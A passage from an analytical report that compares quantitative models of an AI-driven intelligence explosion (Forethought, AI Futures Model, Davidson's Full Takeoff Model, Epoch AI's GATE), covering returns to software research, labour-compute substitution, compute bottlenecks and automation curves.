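Only the first number is a measurement of r. Steps 2 and 5 use indirect evidence, and the other steps are mostly judgement. The final value is close to the starting one only because large adjustments cancel out. The upward adjustments multiply r by 2.9, and the downward ones then reduce the result by about 70% (own calculation).

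Modest changes to the chain can therefore move r across the threshold. Without the adjustment for improvements after training, the median would be 0.83 instead of 1.2. The median falls to 1.02 if a doubling of training efficiency is worth 1.7 doublings of copies, as the experiments suggest, and rises to 1.5 if it is worth 2.5, as the productivity studies suggest (own calculations).

Step 6 is also slightly inconsistent, because it counts from today but puts the limit ten orders of magnitude away, which is roughly Forethought's estimate of the distance from the point when AI takes over research. In a variant of the simulation that starts from today's AI, Forethought puts the limit 14 orders of magnitude away. Using that distance in step 6 would give a median r of about 1.3 (own calculation). The variant skips step 6 because it simulates the progress between today and the point when AI takes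 over research, so it starts with a median r of 1.7 and a range of 0.57 to 5.1.

In its main simulation, Forethought samples the starting value of r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This means r is as likely to start between 0.4 and 0.8 as between 0.8 and 1.6. The chance that r starts above 1 is 58% (own calculation), which is consistent with Forethought's statement that progress will probably accelerate at first. At the median, the acceleration does not last long, because r keeps falling as software approaches its limit and drops below 1 after one sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit (own calculation).

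Forethought also estimates r from running costs alone, which avoids the speculative conversion of better capabilities into extra copies. It again starts from 1.4, then lowers this to about 1 because a gain in training efficiency reduces running costs by a smaller factor. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) and storing numbers at lower precision. It concludes that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without counting capability gains.

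This check is weaker than it looks because it omits the three downward adjustments in steps 4 to 6. Applying them in full would reduce the range to 0.3–0.6 (own calculation). The same adjustments may not be right for running costs, but Forethought does not explain why it omits them entirely. With these numbers, the case for r above 1 depends on capability gains, which are the hardest part to measure.

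### Bias in the data and the weaker of two returns

Two papers from autumn 2026 question estimates of this kind. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing values of r for AI research come only from training efficiency, but a proper estimate would also include the efficiency of running models. Nobody knows whether research effort has similar returns for both kinds of efficiency.

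The existing estimates also come from years when compute was growing rapidly. If growing compute made some of the improvements possible, crediting them all to researchers makes r too high. Forethought tries to correct for this in steps 4 and 5, which together cut r by 58% (own calculation). The paper supports such a correction but does not establish its size. Davidson and Epoch AI make no comparable correction. This matters less in their models, where compute continues to grow, but their values would be too high for a software-only explosion.

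The paper also raises a more general problem with the growth equations behind these models. Economists have tested the equations against growth of a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would involve double-digit rates or higher. Even with a perfect estimate of r from past data, a forecast would therefore rely on the equation far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it.

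*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of returns that Forethought combines. Better software increases the effective compute available for research and shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. In the paper's model, the slower of these two processes eventually limits research capacity, so software progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

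Forethought multiplies its estimate of efficiency returns by a factor for capabilities, so a high value for one can make up for a low value for the other. It can combine them this way because its simulation begins after AI has taken over every research task, when no human bottleneck remains. Before that point, combining them into a single r may hide the constraint that limits progress.

### Why 1.25 and 1.2 are different quantities

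Davidson's 1.25 applies to a doubling of total research input, measured in money, which in the Full Takeoff Model includes both labour and the compute used for experiments. Forethought's 1.2 applies to a doubling of cognitive labour alone, with compute held fixed. Doubling one input should yield less progress than doubling both, so these similar values imply quite different views about how productive research is.

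Forethought's median exponents allow a rough comparison with Davidson's returns. They are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α (labour's share of research input) and 0.25 for β. If labour and compute both double, α drops out and Forethought's returns are 0.6/0.25, or 2.4, compared with Davidson's 1.25. For labour alone, multiplying Davidson's figure by Forethought's labour share gives about 0.63, compared with Forethought's 1.2 (own calculations). Forethought's returns are about twice as high on both measures. The conversion is only approximate because Davidson combines labour and compute with a different formula.

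Kokotajlo's preferred value of 2.5 for the Full Takeoff Model is almost the same as Forethought's 2.4, but for different reasons. Kokotajlo wanted a faster rate of historical software progress, while Forethought's figure is high mainly because it also counts improvements in capabilities. Part of the gap between 1.25 and 2.4 therefore comes from the models measuring software in different units.

GATE's returns, whether 0.44 or 1.25, cannot be compared with the threshold of 1, because the planner sets the research budgets.

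The models also differ in their parallel penalty, λ. GATE uses a value of 0.4 from chess, before the price factor, and Forethought uses 0.6. Forethought multiplies λ by α and samples the product from a range of 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3. The product is sampled independently of r, so a high value for the product also implies a high β.

### Converting the AI Futures figures

The AI Futures Project describes the strength of the feedback loop with a ratio, b. The research speed-up is the factor by which AI help speeds up software progress, and each doubling of it takes b times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates when b is below 1. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast had a b of about 0.7. In the median case of the AI Futures Model, b is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

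The 1.2 comes from two exponents. One is β, which is 0.315 and measures how much harder ideas become to find. The other is m, the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles, which is 0.248. With chips held constant, one doubling of software has two effects:

- Better taste makes research 19% faster, a factor of 2^0.248.
- Harder problems slow the growth of software by a factor of 1.24, or 2^0.315.

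The slowdown is slightly larger than the gain, so each doubling of software takes about 5% longer than the last. The research speed-up doubles after about four doublings of software (1/0.248), by which point a software doubling takes about 20% longer than it did at the start.

In general, each doubling of software takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the one before, and the speed-up doubles after 1/m doublings of software. Compounding the first ratio over that many doublings gives

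b = 2^((β − m)/m) = 2^(β/m − 1) = 2^(1/r − 1)

where r is m/β. Solving for r gives

r = 1 / (1 + log₂ b)

A b of 0.7 corresponds to an r of about 2.1, and a b of 1.2 to an r of about 0.8 (own calculations). The AI Futures Project uses the same formula for b. It reports that the AI 2027 forecast had an r of 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another, which gives b values of 0.64 and 0.78. An r of 2.1 lies between the two reported values, so it is a reasonable single figure for an r that changed.

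The formula also works for Forethought's model if λα replaces m. The parallel penalty then cancels out, so models with the same r have the same b even if their penalties differ (own calculation). Forethought's median r of 1.2 corresponds to a b of 0.89.

Forethought, however, publishes a different ratio, for successive doublings of *software*. At its median this ratio is 0.97 (own calculation), because software has to double more than three times before the research speed-up doubles once. Comparing 0.97 with the AI Futures Project's figures would make Forethought's feedback loop look weaker than it is. The pace of software progress rises more slowly than the research speed-up, because harder problems cancel part of the gain. With an r of 2.5, Forethought expects the pace to double roughly once for every five doublings of software.

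The table puts the models in common units. It assumes that AI does all software research and that compute is fixed.

| Model | Published figure | r | b | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | b about 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 | not published |
| Forethought's simulation | r = 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.89 | 58% |
| AI Futures Model | b = 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 38% |
| Full Takeoff Model | r = 1.25, for money | about 0.6 | about 1.5 | not published |

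The values in the last three columns were calculated for this report, except for Forethought's r of 1.2, the two published values of b and the 38% figure. The Full Takeoff Model's row depends on Forethought's labour share and is the roughest estimate. GATE has no row because AI does not do research directly in that model.

A taste-only singularity (b below 1) occurs in 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations. In 17% of all simulations, b is below 0.7, which makes the loop at least as strong as in the AI 2027 forecast. Forethought's range for r gives about a 25% chance of a loop that strong (own calculation). Under the formula, b cannot fall below 0.5, however high r is.

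The AI Futures Model also links early automation with strong feedback. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have a b below the AI 2027 value. The modellers assumed that coding ability and research taste tend to improve quickly in the same scenarios.

The AI Futures Project chose its lower r partly because it changed its method. For the AI 2027 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland inferred r from their guess about how long human researchers would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, a method the project now calls crude. The new value combines three estimates: how much more valuable the best researcher's experiments are than the median researcher's, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas become harder to find. The project attributes most of the change in r to the estimate of how quickly taste improves.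 It describes its new estimate of how quickly ideas become harder to find as fairly aggressive.

The project also thinks Forethought's unit, the equivalent number of parallel workers, is less natural than research taste. A model built on taste avoids most of Forethought's separate adjustments, but it replaces them with an uncertain estimate of how quickly taste improves.

The 0.8 covers only the feedback from taste in the AI Futures Model. In the full simulation, automated coding also helps and compute keeps growing, so takeoff is faster than in a software-only model with the same b. A median r below 1 therefore doesn't mean that AI stops short of superintelligence in the median simulation.

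### Returns to hardware research

Davidson and Epoch AI both assume much higher returns to hardware research than to software research. Davidson found that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research gave about five doublings of computation per dollar. Epoch AI's *GATE* uses his estimate and reports it more precisely as 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, based on graphics processors released from 2006 to 2022. Because *GATE* took its value from Davidson, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

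Hardware has improved more slowly than software despite these high returns, because cumulative spending on hardware research has grown by only about 5% a year. The cumulative total also responds slowly to increases in annual spending. Davidson expects annual spending to grow by 17% a year once investors recognise the potential of advanced AI, but even then the cumulative total would take about eight years to start growing by more than 10% a year.

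GATE's hardware returns have the same problem as its software returns. The paper divides 0.4 by 5.2 to get φ but uses a λ of 0.14, so the returns in its equation are about 1.8 rather than 5.2 (own calculation). The price factor is harder to justify for hardware than for software, because Davidson calculated the 5.2 from spending. That figure already reflects what a dollar buys, so applying a price factor seems to discount it twice.

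The AI 2027 takeoff forecast, the AI Futures Model and Forethought's simulation have no hardware returns, because better AI in these models does not lead to better chips. Their software returns therefore matter much more. If AI did all the research on both software and chips, and research input grew in proportion to effective compute, progress would accelerate whenever the two returns added up to more than 1 (own calculation). Davidson's add up to about 6.5, so his choice between 1.25 and 2.5 for software would affect how quickly progress accelerates but not whether it does. In practice, hardware gains reach only newly made chips, and factories take years to build. A model that covers only the first months of takeoff can therefore reasonably leave out the hardware loop, but over several years, including it could change a predicted slowdown into an acceleration.

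## How far labour, compute and tasks can substitute for one another

AI that can do research could supply far more labour than any company could hire. How much this would speed up research depends on what stays scarce. At first that includes people to do the tasks AI can't, and for much longer it includes the chips needed to run experiments. A takeoff model has to assume how far abundant AI labour can make up for these shortages, usually by setting the substitution parameter ρ.

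The parameter ρ can describe substitution between tasks or between labour and experiment compute. A low ρ between tasks slows the approach to full automation, because a shortage of human workers limits progress until AI can do every task. A low ρ between labour and compute can also stop an acceleration after full automation, because compute remains scarce for as long as labour grows faster than compute.

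Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how strongly companies change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The two parameters are related by

σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

so σ is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1, and a fixed supply of one then limits what the other can achieve. They are substitutes if σ is above 1.

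| Model | What substitutes for what | ρ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | one coding task for another | −2 | 0.33 |
| GATE | one labour task for another, whole economy | −0.65 | 0.61 |
| Full Takeoff Model | one cognitive task for another | −0.5 | 0.67 |
| Full Takeoff Model | labour for capital, goods and services | about −0.39 | 0.72 |
| Full Takeoff Model | labour for capital, hardware research | about −0.26 | 0.79 |
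| AI Futures Model | coding labour for experiment compute | −0.155 | 0.87 |
| Forethought's simulation | research labour for experiment compute | 0 | 1 |

The two values for capital are this report's own calculations, explained below, from limits that Davidson gives. The table has no GATE entry for substitution between labour and experiment compute because that model measures research only in dollars.

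### Tasks that people still do

Davidson set ρ to −0.5 for substitution between tasks. With this value, his formula implies that automating a fraction x of tasks can multiply output by at most (1/(1 − x))³, so automating half of all tasks can raise output at most eightfold. The next table gives the same limit for other values (own calculations). The last column assumes that tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, as METR does in its simple timelines model.

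| Tasks automated | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.65 | ρ = −2 | No substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 8 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 350 | 32 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 million | 120,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The choice of ρ makes little difference early on but a very large one near the end. The largest figures cannot be reached in practice, because they require unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks. The figures for ρ = −2 also describe a smaller quantity than the others, because the AI Futures Model uses that value only for coding and then applies a parallel penalty, which takes roughly the square root of the total. A thousandfold increase in coding labour thus counts as a 32-fold increase (own calculation) before the model combines it with experiment compute.

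These limits also assume that people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks. In an Epoch AI example where they don't move and ρ is −0.5, unlimited labour on a third of all tasks raises output by a factor of 2.25. If the displaced workers moved, the factor would be about 3.4 (own calculation). Davidson expects slow reallocation to matter more in the wider economy than in AI research, where AI is more likely to take over parts of a job than whole jobs.

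The evidence for any of these values is indirect. For GATE, Epoch AI started from published long-run elasticities for the whole economy, which range from 0.45 to 0.87 (ρ from −1.22 to −0.15). It took the midpoint of the two ρ values, which it reports as about −0.65, though it is closer to −0.69 (own calculation). It allows ρ to range from −5 to −0.2.

The published elasticities measure how well capital substitutes for labour, but Epoch AI uses them for substitution between different kinds of labour. For substitution between capital and labour, GATE uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of 1, above the published range. Epoch AI's choice is partly justified because, if machines do some tasks and people do others, how well machines can replace people overall depends on how well one task can replace another. The capital-labour elasticity is therefore some evidence about substitution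 between tasks. But the published estimates come from ordinary industries, where neither capital nor labour became thousands of times more abundant.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that nobody has directly estimated the elasticity of substitution across AI research tasks. It borrows GATE's value of 0.61 and notes that other growth models use similar values, including 0.5 in a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. These values all draw on the same kind of economy-wide data, so their agreement is weak evidence about AI research.

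The paper's results nevertheless depend only weakly on σ. In its model, an intelligence explosion requires the limit set by human-only tasks to double more than once each time cumulative research input doubles. The central estimate is 3.45 doublings. With no substitution (σ = 0), it falls to about 1.35 (own calculation), which is still enough. In the central case, the human-only share of research shrinks so quickly that an explosion doesn't require the remaining tasks to be easy to replace. Learning the true σ would remove only about 2% of the paper's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

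Other modellers reached similar conclusions. Davidson ranks the strength of the bottleneck from unautomated research tasks sixth among the seven parameters that most affect takeoff speed. Potlogea and Ho found that bottlenecks between tasks held back growth less than they had expected, and that even much more negative values of ρ usually did not prevent a large acceleration.

Measurements of present AI use are unlikely to narrow the range much. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* considers researchers who produce about eight times as much code with AI as without it, and estimates that AI makes them about 2.8 times as productive overall. If coding and other work are complements, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. AI must then have sped up coding more than eightfold to explain the extra code, but each gain in coding speed adds less to overall productivity.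 If they are substitutes, both effects reverse. The two effects nearly cancel in either case, so the estimate changes little.

For example, if coding originally took half of the researchers' time, their productivity would rise by a factor of 2.7 with a σ of 0.5 and 2.9 with a σ of 2. But if coding became free and instantaneous, productivity could rise at most fourfold with a σ of 0.5, and without limit with a σ of 2 (own calculations). The same present-day data are therefore consistent with very different predictions.

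A single value of ρ also hides how far more researchers can substitute for better ones. Most takeoff models add up research labour in units of equivalent workers, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues instead that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore lets quantity replace quality only within a task that AI can already do. This is more plausible, but it excludes an intelligence explosion driven by AI with superhuman research taste, because the paper counts better taste only as higher efficiency on one task.

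### How far labour can go with fixed compute

When AI does all research tasks, only substitution between labour and compute still matters. In the CES formula for research input R, set labour L and experiment compute C to 1 at the start, then hold C fixed and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

R = (1 − α)^(1/ρ)

The ceiling on research input, however much labour AI supplies, is 2^(−1/ρ) when labour and compute have equal shares. The Cobb-Douglas case has no ceiling.

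The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ when ρ is close to zero, and also to the share of compute, 1 − α (own calculations):

| ρ | Compute's share 30% | Compute's share 50% | Compute's share 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| −0.155 | 2,400 | 87 | 14 |
| −0.2 | 410 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.65 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

Real shares can be quite different from the equal shares used for illustration. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, the shares in the formula match the shares of its research spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.7 on cognitive labour, because labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending in United States data. Labour's share is much smaller at AI companies, where compute makes up about two thirds of research spending, according to an estimate by Anson Ho and Parker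 Whitfill cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. At a ρ of −0.155, reducing labour's share from 70% to one third lowers the ceiling from about 2,400 to 14.

The shares of labour and compute also change as labour becomes more abundant. Forethought's simulation starts when AI has multiplied research labour by 900. If labour and compute had equal shares before that and ρ were −0.155, research input would have risen 13-fold by the start, compute's share would be 74%, and adding more labour could raise research input at most another sevenfold (own calculations). A modeller who measures shares at human companies and applies them at the start of an intelligence explosion will overestimate how much extra labour can still raise research input.

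The pace of progress rises by less than research input does, because of the parallel penalty. With Forethought's median λ of 0.6, a 32-fold increase in research input makes software progress about eight times as fast, and a 2.9-fold increase makes it less than twice as fast (own calculations).

Davidson states his assumptions about capital as ceilings. He guesses that with unlimited AI workers and no extra capital, the world economy could grow about sixfold and hardware research could speed up about a hundredfold. He thinks billions of very fast digital minds could accelerate research enormously but could not increase the supply of goods and services by nearly as much. He says about half of world output goes to labour, so the sixfold ceiling implies a ρ of about −0.39 for goods and services. For hardware research, the hundredfold ceiling and a capital share of 30% imply a ρ of about −0.26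 (own calculations).

In the Full Takeoff Model, experiment compute is the capital input to software research. The supply of compute grows throughout the simulation, so the ceiling on research output keeps rising. Forethought holds compute constant but assumes a ρ of 0, which removes the ceiling.

That assumption matters even if the true value of ρ is only slightly negative. Suppose labour and compute start with equal shares and r starts at Forethought's median of 1.2. With a ρ of −0.155, a tenfold increase in AI labour would lower labour's share from 50% to 41% and r to 0.99 (own calculation). Progress would still be much faster than at the start, but it would no longer be accelerating, because that requires r to be above 1. This reduction in r would add to the one Forethought already applies as software approaches its limit.

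The AI Futures Model uses the same ρ of −0.155 with a different effect, because the ceiling applies only to coding labour. Research taste is outside the formula and multiplies experiment throughput, so better taste can keep speeding up research when more coding no longer helps. In Forethought's simulation, better research judgement counts as extra cognitive labour, so the same negative ρ would limit its value too. The AI Futures Model's most important form of research ability therefore avoids the compute bottleneck altogether, although comparing only the two models' ρ values would suggest that it has the tighter bottleneck.

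Whether taste belongs outside the formula is debatable. A researcher with better taste chooses experiments that reveal more per unit of compute, which supports multiplying throughput by taste. But researchers also acquire taste by seeing the results of experiments, so a shortage of compute could slow the growth of taste, an effect the model omits.

The AI Futures Project's estimate of its ceiling, the speed-up from unlimited coding labour, has a 90% range of 2 to 201. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 20, which would fit a ρ of −0.155 if compute's share were about 63% (own calculation). The model also applies separate diminishing returns to extra compute, so a tenfold increase counts as only about 4.5-fold.

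### The compute-bottleneck objection

Researchers at Epoch AI have used the CES formula to challenge the idea of a software intelligence explosion. The most informative tests of new ideas may need large amounts of compute. If labour and compute are complements, a shortage of compute would soon limit what millions of AI researchers could do. With GATE's substitution parameter of −0.65 and equal shares for labour and compute, research input could never exceed 2.9 times its starting level if compute stayed fixed. Forethought's 900-fold increase in labour would bring it almost to that limit (own calculation), and progress would then slow as improvements became harder to find.

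Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the conditions for growth in software efficiency to explode when compute is fixed and AI can fully replace human researchers. In the notation used here:

- If σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β. Labour's share drops out, because labour can eventually do the work of compute.
- If σ is exactly 1, λα must be greater than β, which is Forethought's condition.
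- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that improvements become *easier* to find as software gets better.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible. It would mean that a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. For σ above 1, Forethought's median values of λ and β would give an eventual r of 2.4 instead of 1.2 (own calculation). Whether the inputs are slight complements or slight substitutes is therefore decisive in the long run.

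It matters less for takeoff duration, because the conditions describe unlimited growth, and a takeoff needs only enough progress to reach its final milestone. With a ceiling of 32 and a λ of 0.6, software could for a time make a year's progress in about six and a half weeks (own calculation). That may be enough if superintelligence is only a few years of progress away, even though growth would never be explosive in Whitfill and Wu's sense. With a ceiling of 2.9 and the same λ, a year's progress would take more than six months.

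Davidson replied in a 2025 post, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Whitfill and Wu recommend as a summary of the debate. In his 2023 report, he had already accepted that expensive experiments and training runs lasting several months could slow software progress after full automation, but he still expected superintelligence within a year. His case depends on AI systems using compute much better than human researchers do. According to Whitfill and Wu, this might be done by putting more labour into designing and selecting experiments, or into running small experiments first to improve the large ones.

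Past software progress is also a reason to doubt that the number of experiments at the scale of the largest models is a hard limit. If Forethought is right that growing compute never let companies run more of these experiments, software kept improving anyway. Under a hard limit, hiring more researchers should have achieved little.

The ceiling also depends on which input is scarce today. Suppose labour and compute had equal shares a few years ago, ρ is −0.65, and compute has since grown a hundredfold while labour has stayed the same. Labour would now be the scarce input, and an unlimited supply of it would raise research input by a factor of about 108, compared with 2.9 when the shares were equal (own calculation). The ceiling can be low today only if compute is still scarce after years of rapid growth. If labour and compute are strong complements, compute would then have been so scarce before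 this growth that extra researchers would have contributed almost nothing. That is hard to believe, which counts against very negative values of ρ.

This argument is weaker if experiments have to grow with the models they test. A hundred times as much compute then allows no more experiments if each one needs a hundred times as much, so compute may be as scarce as before. The supply of labour has also grown, though by much less than compute. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether researchers need raw computation or experiments close to the size of the largest models.

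The CES formula also leaves out time. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and a large model can take months to train. Even a company with plenty of chips cannot always shorten these delays by running more work in parallel. So even if compute puts no ceiling on progress, a takeoff model that ignores these delays can predict too fast a takeoff.

### Estimates from AI companies' spending

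Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of labour and compute for the research it wanted to do. If labour became more expensive relative to compute, the company should have used more compute per employee, and the strength of this response gives σ. They estimated it by regressing the logarithm of compute per employee on the logarithm of the ratio of wages to compute prices, allowing for fixed differences between companies.

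They did this in two ways, with opposite results:

| Version | Research inputs | σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | labour and research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Frontier experiments | labour and near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 |

In the baseline version, labour and compute are strong substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies responded by spending a larger share of their research budgets on it.

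The frontier version counts the experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. An experiment therefore becomes more expensive as models grow. Because the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, the same shift in spending now implies that labour and experiments are complements. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. A true elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

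Neither version supports the values used in the takeoff models. The baseline σ corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6 (own calculation), which implies easier substitution than in any of the models, while a σ of zero implies much harder substitution than the AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.155. The models' values lie in the wide range between the two estimates, and Whitfill and Wu's main results give no reason to prefer one value in that range to another.

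The largest weakness is the data on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies and years, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This affects the frontier version most, because the number of near-frontier experiments depends on that ratio. They acknowledge that they in effect assumed this number never changed.

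The frontier estimate is hard to interpret. Research compute is always a third of training compute, so training compute appears on both sides of the regression, which in itself makes the fit closer. The result also conflicts with the companies' behaviour. If the number of experiments was constant and labour could not substitute for experiments, hiring more researchers would have added nothing, yet the companies kept hiring. More likely, the number of experiments did change, or researchers could make up for some of the shortage of experiments.

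Whitfill and Wu see an argument against the baseline version too. If raw compute were the right input, controlling for training compute should not change the estimate, but the estimate changes completely. This test would be more convincing with independent data on research compute, because with the fixed ratio, the control variable is almost the same as part of the regression's outcome variable.

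The other data are also rough. Headcounts include staff who do no research, many wages come from job postings and salary websites, and the mix of chips at each company is partly guesswork. Wages may also rise because researchers have become better at using compute, which would distort the estimate. To reduce this distortion, Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using only wage differences that came from local pay levels. The results barely changed, at 2.77 for the baseline version and 0.13 for frontier experiments.

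Other checks moved the baseline estimate more:

| Check | Baseline σ | Frontier σ |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which makes labour and compute slight complements rather than substitutes. It corresponds to a ρ of −0.12 (own calculation), close to the AI Futures Model's value. The estimates of 1.49 and 0.89 have standard errors of 0.67 and 0.10, so neither is clearly different from 1, the Cobb-Douglas value that Forethought uses. The baseline data therefore favour substitution less strongly than the headline figure of 2.58 suggests.

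Even a precise estimate from these companies would describe only how they responded to past price changes, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour and change its quality while compute stayed fixed. In the frontier version, Whitfill and Wu include a factor for how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. If this factor is constant, it does not affect whether an explosion is possible. But if AI researchers became steadily better at extrapolating from small experiments, the effective number of experiments would grow without new chips, and compute would limit progress less. Whitfill and Wu cannot measure this effect with their data, because they assume that AI contributed no research labour during the period.

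*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, still relies on these two estimates as its only evidence from AI companies. It treats them as indirect because they concern compute for training and experiments, while its own model covers the compute that runs AI researchers. The model omits experiment compute, which the paper names as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks to an explosion. Whitfill and Wu plan to measure the elasticity in randomised trials rather than infer it from company spending.

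## How much compute it takes to automate more tasks

An automation curve gives the share of tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. It therefore determines how much more effective compute AI needs to go from doing half of the tasks to doing all of them. How much output rises once AI can do half of the tasks depends on substitution between tasks.

Two parameters largely determine how much compute it takes to automate more tasks. The training requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every task. The effective FLOP gap is the ratio of that requirement to the compute needed for the first substantial share of tasks. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic.) Takeoff lasts roughly as long as effective compute takes to grow by that ratio. Davidson ranks these two parameters first and second among those that affect takeoff speed in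 the Full Takeoff Model, and Epoch AI counts both among the most important in GATE.

### The curve in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive work would take 10^36 FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. His guess for AI able to do 20% of that work is 10^32 FLOP, four orders of magnitude lower, but he thinks a gap of one to eight orders of magnitude is plausible.

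The model's code derives the rest of the curve from these two numbers. It first takes the seventh root of the gap, which is about 3.7 in the best-guess case. It then divides the training requirement by a power of this root to get the compute for each lower level of automation. The power is 4 for 50% automation, 7 for 20%, 8.5 for 10%, 9.5 for 5%, and 10.5 for the point where automation begins. Between these points, the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

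With the best-guess numbers, each order of magnitude of effective compute automates more tasks as automation progresses. The rate rises from about 12% of all tasks per order of magnitude, when 10% to 20% of tasks are automated, to about 22%, when 50% to 100% are automated (own calculation). This shortens the last part of takeoff.

The best-guess values give a takeoff of about five years, longer than the median of 2.9 years across Davidson's random simulations. The median is shorter partly because he discarded combinations of values that would have let AI automate more than 1% of the economy already. This rules out a wide gap combined with a low training requirement, so the median gap in the remaining simulations is only 3.3 orders of magnitude. When Davidson tried much lower training requirements, with a median of about 10^31, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

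If the training requirement stays the same, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but brings full automation sooner, because AI starts to help with research and attract investment at a lower level of compute.

### The curve in GATE

Epoch AI sets GATE's training requirement slightly higher, at 10^36.5 FLOP. It assumes that the gap is 55% of the distance, in orders of magnitude, from the largest training run at the start of 2025 to this requirement. For that run it uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP, its estimate for Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra. The distance is therefore 10.8 orders of magnitude and the gap is about 5.9, so automation starts to rise at about 3.6 × 10^30 FLOP (own calculation).

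The paper is inconsistent about how much AI has automated at that point. Epoch AI's written definition starts the gap at the easiest task that AI has not yet automated, but the formula beside it starts the gap at 20% automation. The equation for the automation curve matches the written definition. It holds automation at its initial level of 10% until compute reaches the threshold, then raises it to 100% in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. AI therefore reaches 20% automation at about 1.7 × 10^31 FLOP, and the gap by Davidson's definition is 5.3 orders of magnitude instead of 5.9 (own calculation). The paper also gives the gap fraction as 0.55 in one place and 0.52 in another. The lower figure would narrow the full gap to 5.6 orders of magnitude, but the online documentation uses 0.55.

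The table compares the two curves (own calculations, except for the values at 100% and Davidson's at 20%).

| Share of tasks AI can do | Full Takeoff Model (2020 software) | GATE (2025 software) |
|---|---|---|
| Automation begins | 10^30 | already at 10% |
| 5% | 3.7 × 10^30 | already automated |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 | rises from here at 3.6 × 10^30 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 1.7 × 10^31 |
| 50% | 5.2 × 10^33 | 1.6 × 10^33 |
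| 100% | 10^36 | 3.2 × 10^36 |

In GATE, 50% automation appears to require only a third as much compute as in the Full Takeoff Model, but the columns use different units. Epoch AI took GATE's training requirement from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report and describes no conversion to 2025 software. At GATE's initial rate of software progress, software would have improved about 13-fold from 2020 to 2025. If Cotra's figure refers to 2020 algorithms, as Davidson's does, Epoch AI should have divided it by about 13 to convert it. If Epoch AI did convert it, GATE's requirement for 50% automation is about 2 × 10^34 in Davidson's units, four times his value (own calculations).

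The two models' percentages also differ somewhat in what they count. To support its initial 10%, *GATE* cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that automation changed the task content of production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. Much of that change must have come from older machines and software. Davidson, who counts only AI, put the share automated in 2023 below 1%. If GATE's percentages covered only the 90% of tasks not automated at the start, its gap from 20% to 100% would be about 4.8 orders of magnitude, closer to Davidson's four (own calculation).

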